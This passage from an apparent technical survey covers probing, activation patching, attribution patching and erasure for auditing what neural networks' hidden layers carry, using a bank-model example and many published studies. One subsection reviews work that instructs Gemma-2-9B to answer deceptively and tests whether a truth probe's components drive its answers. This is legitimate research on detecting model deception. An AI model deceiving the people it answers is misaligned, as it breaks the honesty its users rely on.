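A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the raw pixels, so perfect probe results for these variables don't show that the networks computed anything. The ball's position is better evidence. In DIAMOND, results after the bottleneck depended heavily on the choice of probe. At one decoder stage, the R² for the ball's horizontal position was −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one.

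Zhang then shifted the activations in layer 5 of IRIS and measured how far the predicted token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero means no change). The size of the shift correlated at 0.97 with the change in the predictions, for each ball coordinate and for the paddle. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. By comparison, replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks gave a divergence above 1.0.

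Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these variables. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a larger shift in almost any direction that affects later layers will change the predictions more. A comparison with random directions would help, but the study reports neither that nor any shifts for DIAMOND. The sixteenfold gap between paddle and ball is more interesting, although the same α may move the two objects by different numbers of pixels. Dividing each effect by the change in the probe's output would make the two effects comparable.

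Two studies of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello used a stricter test. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) changed the activations until a probe decoded a board with one tile changed, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on that board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) made the same check after adding a linear probe's direction to the activations at every layer. The equivalent test for the bank checks whether the score changes by the right amount, not just whether it changes.

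Shifting hidden activations along a probe's weights to change one field may also change others. If h₁ = postcode + income and h₂ = income, the probe computes postcode as h₁ − h₂. The shift that increases postcode therefore raises h₁ and lowers h₂, which also lowers income. Increasing postcode alone would raise only h₁.

### Attribution patching

Patching every layer for every field takes many runs. *Attribution patching* replaces them with a gradient estimate:

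$$\text{through-layer} \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\big(h_j(x') - h_j(x)\big).$$

One backward pass through the run on x gives the derivatives for all layers, so the auditor needs only one more forward run for each changed input.

The estimate assumes that the output is linear in the patched activations. In a smooth network, the main error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to them. Saturation can make the estimate zero even when patching has a large effect, just as it can make the gradient for an input field zero even when the field affects the output.

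Researchers have mostly measured the estimate's errors on internal components such as attention heads, not on named fields. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found an R² of only 0.27 between estimated and measured effects, and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) identified two reasons the estimate misses components: attention saturates, and positive and negative effects cancel.

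In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 model-task combinations. For the five components with the largest true effects, the estimate's average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In GPT-2, the estimate for one attention head was too small by a factor of 4.4, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th.

They also propose a warning score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. In one model, flagging every component that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of the errors larger than half the true effect, though only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. Adding the second-order term usually makes the estimate more accurate. On one GPT-2 task it cut the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five steps cut it to 3%. But on a task where the activations changed a lot, the one-step correction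 raised the error from 22% to 47%.

Exact patches of a few components can help correct the estimates for the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that many errors on a prompt had the same sign. The researchers patched a sample of components, shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and used the rest of their exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using all the exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

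### Objections and controls

Patched activations may be unlike any that the network produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a small example with three ReLU units, whose sum is positive for class A and zero for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state makes the sum positive, but in one of the two cases the whole sum comes from a unit that is zero for every natural input. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence of how the network recognises class A. The paper also finds that three common interventions on real models produce unnatural states.

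Patching a complete layer avoids much of this, because the inserted activations come from a real run. In a network without skip connections, everything after the patch is identical to the run on x′, so the patched state is unnatural only if x′ is. With skip connections, the hidden layer may hold one postcode while the skip carries another. Four controls help:

- Choose replacement postcodes that occur among similar applicants.
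- Move the layer from h(x) to h(x′) in steps, and look for sudden jumps in the output.
- Check whether the patch switches on any unit that stays off for all real applicants.
- Compare a shift along a probe's direction with a random shift of the same length, as *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does.

Later layers may also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another can compensate for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads in several models, but described the process as imperfect and noisy.

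Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They gradually weakened a signal in four language models and measured how 81 later directions responded. The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened, and 52 of those directions pushed against the signal. On this account, the opposing directions were already active before the removal and their opposition shrinks with the signal, so nothing new switches on.

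Compensation should be counted when an auditor asks how postcode affects approvals through a layer, but it misleads an auditor who takes a small effect as proof that the layer doesn't carry postcode. Suppose the output is the larger of a hidden unit and a skip value, both copies of one field, and the field rises from 0 to 1. Inserting the hidden unit's new value into the original run raises the output from 0 to 1, but restoring its old value in the changed run leaves the output at 1, because the skip value is still 1.

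The control is to patch in both directions, by inserting activations and by removing them, and to patch groups of components as well as single ones. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied heads in GPT-2 Small that help the model work out which of two people receives something in a sentence. Inserting the most important head's activations had an effect of 2.58, compared with 0.29 for removing them. Inserting isn't always better, though, because it missed heads that matter only when other heads are active.

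Erasing a field can damage others that are correlated with it. Let income and postcode have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. A layer holds income in h₁ and postcode in h₂, and the output reads only h₁, so postcode has no through-layer effect. LEACE nevertheless changes the output, because it removes everything in h₁ that has a linear relation to postcode:

$$h_1 = \text{income} - 0.6\cdot\text{postcode}, \qquad h_2 = 0 .$$

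The R² for income falls from 1 to 0.64. The auditor can instead erase only the part of postcode that income doesn't predict. This leaves h₁ unchanged and turns h₂ into 0.6·income, so the output stays the same, but a probe can still predict postcode from income with an R² of 0.36. With either method, the auditor should run probes for the other fields before and after erasure. Erasing an unrelated field shows how much damage erasure does by itself.

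### A procedure for the auditor

The total effect of changing an input field should be measured early, because patching can reveal little if that effect is small. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how Mistral-7B predicts survey answers for people of a stated age, party, race or religion. Replacing the person's whole identity moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error, and patching one to three attention heads had no visible effect.

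Robbani then patched all 32 heads of one layer. For age and party, this recovered 41% of the total effect, and 59% of trials moved in the expected direction, compared with 32% for random heads. The result was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

For the bank, the steps are:

1. Choose the output, the applicants, the layers and several realistic replacement postcodes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises changing the relevant information while keeping the rest of the input as similar as possible.
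2. Find the skip connections around each layer, and decide whether to patch a complete layer, one block's output or several blocks together.
3. Measure the total effect of changing postcode. If it is near zero, continue anyway, because two routes may cancel.
4. Compute attribution for the same changes, and use attribution patching to estimate the effect through each layer.
5. Patch the layers with large or doubtful estimates, and a random sample of the others. Patch in both directions and record the direct effect and the interaction.
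6. Repeat the patches with activations from the same applicant, which should change nothing, and with a change to an unrelated field.
7. Train probes for postcode with the controls described earlier. If the bank may reuse a layer, probe it even if its attribution and patching effects are zero.
8. Use erasure or shifts only as further evidence, and check the other fields each time.

Each conclusion in the table applies to one layer and one output. "Low" recoverability means none of the probes could recover the field. In a network without skip connections, high attribution with a zero through-layer effect points to a mistake or a difference between the changes tested.

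| Attribution | Recoverability | Through-layer effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Nonzero | The output depends on the field through this layer, and another model could read the field there. |
| High | High | Near zero | The layer contains the field, but the field's influence on this output goes around the layer. |
| High | Low | Nonzero | The output depends on the field through this layer, but the layer mixes it with other fields or holds it too faintly for these probes. |
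| High | Low | Near zero | The field bypasses the layer, as d did in the four-field network. |
| Low | High | Nonzero | The layer contains the field and the output depends on it there. Another route cancels the effect, or the attribution method missed it. |
| Low | High | Near zero | The layer contains the field, but this output doesn't depend on it there. Another model could still use it. |
| Low | Low | Nonzero | The layer responds to the field, although attribution and the probes both missed it. Try other baselines and stronger probes. |
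| Low | Low | Near zero | There is no sign of the field in this layer, for the probes, applicants and changes tested. |

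## Studies that compare attribution or use with hidden-layer content

An experimenter could directly test whether input attribution predicts which fields a trained network carries through its hidden layers. They would compute an attribution score for every field, train probes for the same fields at every layer, patch those layers, and compare the results. The closest published studies each do only part of this. Most follow tokens or concepts instead of named fields, and several attribute the output to hidden units instead of to the input.

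### Token contributions and token recovery in BERT

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied how much each token position in BERT still depends on the token that started there. They passed 408 sentences of 26 to 92 tokens through a 12-layer version of the model, which holds a separate list of activations, or hidden state, for every position at each layer. They then applied a gradient score and a recovery test to the same hidden states.

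Their score, *Hidden Token Attribution*, is

$$c^{\,l}_{i,j} = \frac{\big\lVert \partial e^{\,l}_j/\partial x_i \big\rVert_2}{\sum_k \big\lVert \partial e^{\,l}_j/\partial x_k \big\rVert_2}.$$

Here xᵢ is the input embedding of token i (the list of numbers that represents it), and e_j^l is the hidden state at position j after layer l. The double bars stand for the norm of all the derivatives. Dividing by the total makes the contributions to each hidden state sum to 1.

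This method applies gradient attribution to a hidden state instead of the model's output, so it measures how strongly each token affects that state but not how strongly later layers use that information.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median contribution of a token to its own position | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token contributes more | 0% | 18% | 30% |

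For the recovery test, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states to input embeddings. They then picked the token in the same sentence whose embedding was closest in angle to the map's output. On held-out sentences, this recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer.

Measured by attribution, a typical token contributes about a tenth of its final hidden state, but it can almost always be recovered from that state. Another token contributes more at 30% of positions, while recovery fails at only 7%. At least 23% of tokens can therefore be recovered from a hidden state that depends more on some other token.

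These results are compatible, partly because the contributions are shares of a total. If BERT mixed the tokens evenly in a sentence of average length (58 tokens), each would contribute 1.7%, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share.

The more general reason is that the score measures how much a token changes the hidden state, whereas recovery depends on whether a reader can tell that change apart from the others. Suppose three tokens carry one number each, and the hidden state at the first position has two activations:

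$$e_1 = (0.1\,x_1,\;\; x_2 + x_3).$$

The gradient norms are 0.1, 1 and 1, so the contributions are 4.8%, 47.6% and 47.6%. A linear map recovers x₁ exactly by multiplying the first activation by 10, but nothing can separate x₂ from x₃ because the state holds only their sum. The token with the lowest contribution is therefore the only one that can be recovered exactly. BERT's skip connections may have a similar effect, since they carry each token's own values forward while attention adds a mixture of the other tokens' values. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that influence in BERT passes largely through skip connections.

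The recovery test is also fairly easy, because the candidates are only the tokens of one sentence rather than BERT's whole vocabulary. The target embeddings include each token's position, so the map could identify the right token from leftover position information. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of this information after layer 3, which makes that explanation less likely for the later layers.

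They also found that how well a map recovers tokens depends on the layer it was trained on. A map trained on layer 1 recovered less than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while one trained on layer 12 recovered 94% at that layer and generally more at earlier layers. An auditor who trained one postcode probe and reused it at every layer could therefore conclude that the network had lost the postcode when only its encoding had changed.

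A low attribution score for a token is poor evidence that a layer has dropped information about that token. Brunner and colleagues didn't test attribution scores for BERT's final output. Those scores would also depend on how later layers use each hidden state.

### Tracing a hidden layer back to weather variables

In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) also attributed a hidden layer to the input, which consisted of named fields. They studied the small version of the weather model Aurora using *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which redistributes scores from one layer backwards through the network to the input. They started at the coarsest layer in the middle of the network and kept only the activations over Europe.

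Kasteleyn and Lucic used the Great Storm of 1987 as their test case. The scores for temperature, wind and sea-level pressure were concentrated around the head of the cyclone and its fronts. In the weather used for comparison, the scores differed between variables and were concentrated around fixed features such as the terrain of Scandinavia. Surface wind also contributed to hidden activations that represent the upper atmosphere, at about 150 hPa. Kasteleyn and Lucic take this as a sign that Aurora has learned how the layers of a storm are related.

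One study checked its relevance scores by masking the 1% of input pixels with the highest relevance in the North Atlantic region and measuring the change in forecast pressure over Europe. The mean squared change was 3.31 times as large as that from masking random pixels.

This is decent evidence that the highlighted pixels affect the forecast, at least for one storm. It is weaker evidence about the hidden layer, because the masked pixels can also affect the forecast through Aurora's long skip connections. The starting scores are also the layer's activations, so a large activation contributes a lot to the attribution even if no later layer uses it. Kasteleyn and Lucic didn't train probes for the same variables at that layer, so we don't know whether the high-scoring variables can be recovered from it, as the shortcut would predict.

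### Physical quantities in a language model

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for quantities that a language model encodes and checked whether the activations encoding them also receive attribution. They simulated three masses joined by springs and gave Qwen3-14B the masses' positions, written as digits, for up to 512 time steps. At each later step, the model received the new positions of two masses and had to predict the position of the third.

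The analysis has three steps:

1. Just before each prediction, record the residual stream at 11 depths, and correlate every activation with a physical quantity such as the system's kinetic energy.
2. Sort the activations into groups, from the most correlated to the least, and compute gradient times activation for each group. The output here is the log probability of the predicted digits.
3. Fit a line through the groups. It slopes upward if the activations that track the quantity best also tend to get the most attribution.

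When the forecasts succeeded, the slopes for energy were clearly positive in the middle layers, while those for the third mass's position and velocity were generally near zero. Yet activations correlated with position throughout the network, and more strongly when the forecast failed. Song and colleagues conclude that position and velocity passively reflect the input, while the model uses energy to make its predictions.

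Position is the closest thing to a field here, because the prompt lists its earlier values. The result looks like a case of information that a network carries despite low attribution, but a flat line doesn't show that the model ignores position. Attribution may be spread evenly over the activations, or the model may use position through many activations that each correlate weakly with it. It would be strange if the model could forecast a mass's next position without using its earlier ones. Few activations in the early layers correlated strongly with velocity, so the sorting there was close to random.

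Song and colleagues did not change any activations, so they did not measure the through-layer effect. They also compared only 20 successful and 20 failed trajectories, and in the failures the model typically defaulted to an almost constant answer.

### Removing what a truth probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) add the missing intervention, though they study a concept rather than an input field. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". A linear probe on layer 20 could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They tested whether the model's answer depended on the same activations as the probe.

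One study used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 components to split a layer's activations. It ranked the components by how closely they aligned with a probe's weights, and again by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings had little in common. They shared only 2 of their top 16 components and 22 of their top 200, although chance would give about 2 of 200. The rank correlation was 0.10.

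Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 components at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Components removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest output gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

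The components with the highest gradients had little effect on the answer. This is likely because the plain gradient ignores how active a component is, so it can give a high rank to one whose removal changes nothing. It has the same weakness when used on input fields. The result therefore provides little evidence about integrated gradients or conductance.

Probe weights alone also don't identify the components that carry most of the effect. Taking activations into account nearly tripled the number of changed answers. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use the information the probe reads.

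The gap between components that rank high in both rankings and those that rank high only in the probe's also depends on the test. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the components on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for the first group and 8.5% for the second. In a separate run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The intervention pushed the model towards answering "False" and did not make it more honest.

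These results come from one layer of one model, and the scores are for hidden components, not input fields. For an auditor, the experiment is mainly a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a high score, because even within that layer, a high gradient did not reliably identify what the output depended on.

### Attribution with a probe as its target

Attribution usually explains a model's output, but it can also explain a probe's reading of a hidden layer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. A language model may continue the report with a harmless word such as "removed", and an attribution for that word may not show that the model has also detected the toxicity.

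They trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt they built two *attribution graphs*, networks of internal components and the connections through which they influence a chosen target. One graph had the next token as its target, and the other had the probe's score, its weighted sum of the residual stream's activations at one layer. They then removed the components that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both. These are the results for two concepts in Gemma:

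| Components removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing what appears only in the token's graph changes the predicted next token in every case but barely changes the toxicity score. An attribution for the next token would therefore miss most of what makes toxicity readable in that layer. This is direct evidence against concluding that a concept is absent because its attribution is low.

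The separation is less clear for truthfulness, because most of the truthfulness score depends on components that both graphs share, and removing the probe-only components changed a quarter of the tokens. The separation failed in Llama, where removing the probe-only components did not change the truthfulness score.

Palit and colleagues also tried to predict recoverability from attribution. They described each probe's graphs with 35 numbers, such as how densely the components connect and how much a few of them dominate, and used these to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer of Gemma. The best model explained 84% of the variation and had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's depth. A simpler linear model explained 33%, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The pattern was weaker in Llama.

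This is the most encouraging result for reading a layer's contents from attribution, but someone has to train the probe before there is a target to attribute. The bank's auditor would still have to train a postcode probe for each layer, though the attribution could help explain why a probe works at one layer and fails at another.

### Patching a network that counts

Some experiments compare probes with interventions but don't measure attribution. They are still relevant to whether attribution can predict what hidden layers carry, because a single attribution score can't predict both how recoverable a field is from a layer and how much effect it has through that layer when the two disagree.

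*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* found such places in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The experimenters trained a 12-layer model to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. Besides the patch tokens, the model has a classification token, from which it computes its final answer.

In one study, researchers removed one object from an image of two to make a second image. They ran the network on both images and copied activations between the runs, including those for the object that appeared in both. Copying the shared object's activations shouldn't change the count, since it replaces an object with the same object, but in the middle layers it did. Copying from the two-object run made the network answer 2 for the image with one object, and copying in the other direction made it answer 1 for the image with two.

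| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the count, one object's token | Weak | Above 90% accuracy |
| Patching an object's token | Changes the answer | No effect |
| Probe for the count, classification token | About 90% accuracy | Above 90% accuracy |
| Patching the classification token | No effect | Changes the answer |

The final-layer object tokens resemble field b in the four-unit example, which was easy to recover but had no weight in the output. By that depth, the classification token seems to already contain the information needed for the output. Patching the classification token at an earlier layer also fails, but the paper tentatively attributes this to later layers, which are still writing the count into the token and overwrite the patched value.

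The middle-layer object tokens are the more surprising case, because they influence the answer even though a probe can barely read the count from a single one. The count could be spread over several object tokens, and a probe that reads them together might find it. Patching also suggests this. When the experimenters copied one object's token from an image with three objects into an image with only that object, the answer rose to 2 but never reached 3.

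The experiment concerns a concept, the number of objects, and the pattern held across 20 pairs of images. It shows that information can affect the output through part of a layer without being easy to read there. An auditor's probe on a few units may therefore miss postcode even when postcode has a high attribution score.

### Perfect probes and local effects in Chameleon-7B

Probes can also detect information throughout a network without showing where the network uses it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained on both images and text draw on what they learned from images when a question contains only words.

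Zhang and colleagues compared 250 navigation questions, which ask whether a list of movements leads back to the start, with 250 logic questions about expressions such as "True and False". In the model Chameleon-7B, a linear probe could tell the two kinds of question apart with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers. They attribute this result to vocabulary. The navigation questions are full of words like "left" and "forward", so a probe can identify them without using any spatial information.

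For the intervention, they computed the difference v between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens, scaled it to length 1, and removed each hidden state's component in that direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h^\top v)\,v .$$

Removing this direction at layer 5 cut accuracy on the navigation questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic questions by 5.6. Navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points when the direction was removed at layer 6 or layer 7, and by at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4. Removing it at layer 20 had no detectable effect. The perfect probe scores did not predict these results.

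The size of the drop calls for some caution because the unmodified model answered only 42% of the navigation questions correctly, which is below chance for questions with two possible answers. Part of the drop may come from the model failing more often to give a usable answer. Removing random directions at the same strength didn't reproduce the effect, so the drop isn't just due to general damage to the model.

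A better probe holds the vocabulary fixed. Zhang and colleagues used one on navigation questions alone to predict whether the end point was ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 the probe was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The direction whose removal harmed the model's answers predicted the end point poorly.

Two other models show how far apart the measurements can get:

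- In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction computed for layer 8 distinguished the navigation and logic questions with 54% accuracy, well below the 82.5% average of random directions. Removing it at that layer alone reduced accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, while a control task hardly changed.
- In one pathway of the model BAGEL, the corresponding direction distinguished the two kinds of question with 73% accuracy at layer 27. Removing it from the last layers did no particular harm to spatial questions.

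A third model, Emu3, answered only 12% to 18% of the navigation questions correctly, although a probe could tell with 90% accuracy whether the end point was ahead or behind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Emu3 has the information and fails to use it. That may be too strong, because the probe may have relied on surface cues, such as how often certain words appear. In Emu3 and most of the other models, this probe worked best at the first layer tested, before the network had done much computation.

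These experiments intervene on a concept and do not measure attribution to input fields. Like the tiny network that Geiger and colleagues built, they give reason to doubt that a network uses information just because its hidden layers contain it.

### Whether networks drop what they do not use

A low attribution score would be stronger evidence that a field is absent from the hidden layers if training reliably removed whatever the task doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether it does, using artificial pictures that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these properties while the other two varied independently. Then they froze the networks and trained linear probes to predict all three properties from the upper layers.

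Training weakened the irrelevant properties but didn't remove them. Probes decoded them less accurately from a trained network than from an untrained one of the same design, but still more accurately than the one-in-seven rate of guessing. The same happened with pictures of large letters made of small ones, where the task was to name either the large letter or the small one. The irrelevant properties persisted in both ResNet-50, which has skip connections, and AlexNet, which doesn't, so their persistence doesn't depend on skip connections.

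Much of the information that a probe could read from the trained network was already readable before training. For example, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. All three properties were harder to read from the fully connected layers that follow, even in the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the first two of those layers to 29 units each, so their small width probably explains some of the loss.

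This result doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem of Boix-Adsera and colleagues, which says that weight decay eventually removes the first-layer weights on a field the output ignores. Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks with weight decay for 90 passes through the data, but they kept the version with the best validation accuracy, which may not have converged. Shape and texture also aren't separate fields. The same pixels carry both, so a network can't discard texture simply by ignoring some of its inputs. A bank's network could drop postcode more easily because postcode has its own column.

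In another of their experiments, which is closer to the problem of correlated fields, shape and colour always went together, so either was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly readable, while shape was less readable in some layers of AlexNet than before training. In general, the networks favoured whichever property was easier to read from the untrained network. If a bank's network treated income and salary like this, the less favoured field could have a low attribution score and low recoverability, as the shortcut assumes.

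The shortcut has less support in networks trained on ordinary photographs, which tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that probes could read shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for texture. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling step, texture was easier to read than shape, but accuracy for shape was still 66.2%. Both networks therefore preserved shape well in these layers, even though it had less influence on the label. Shape became harder to read in the last layers of both, which suggests that much of the discarding happens close to the output.

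Neither experiment computed attribution scores. The evidence for what each network uses comes from the task or from the network's answers, but a property irrelevant to the label could still influence the output a little. Both experiments also used classifiers that are small and old by current standards.

The newer experiments suggest that a network sometimes computes information it doesn't use, rather than just carrying it over from the input. In the counting transformer, the object tokens carried little information about the total count in the early layers. The count could be read from them with over 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where patching them no longer changed the answer. Training had not removed this apparently useless computation, plausibly because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weight decay can't switch it off at the object tokens without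 also disturbing it at the classification token.
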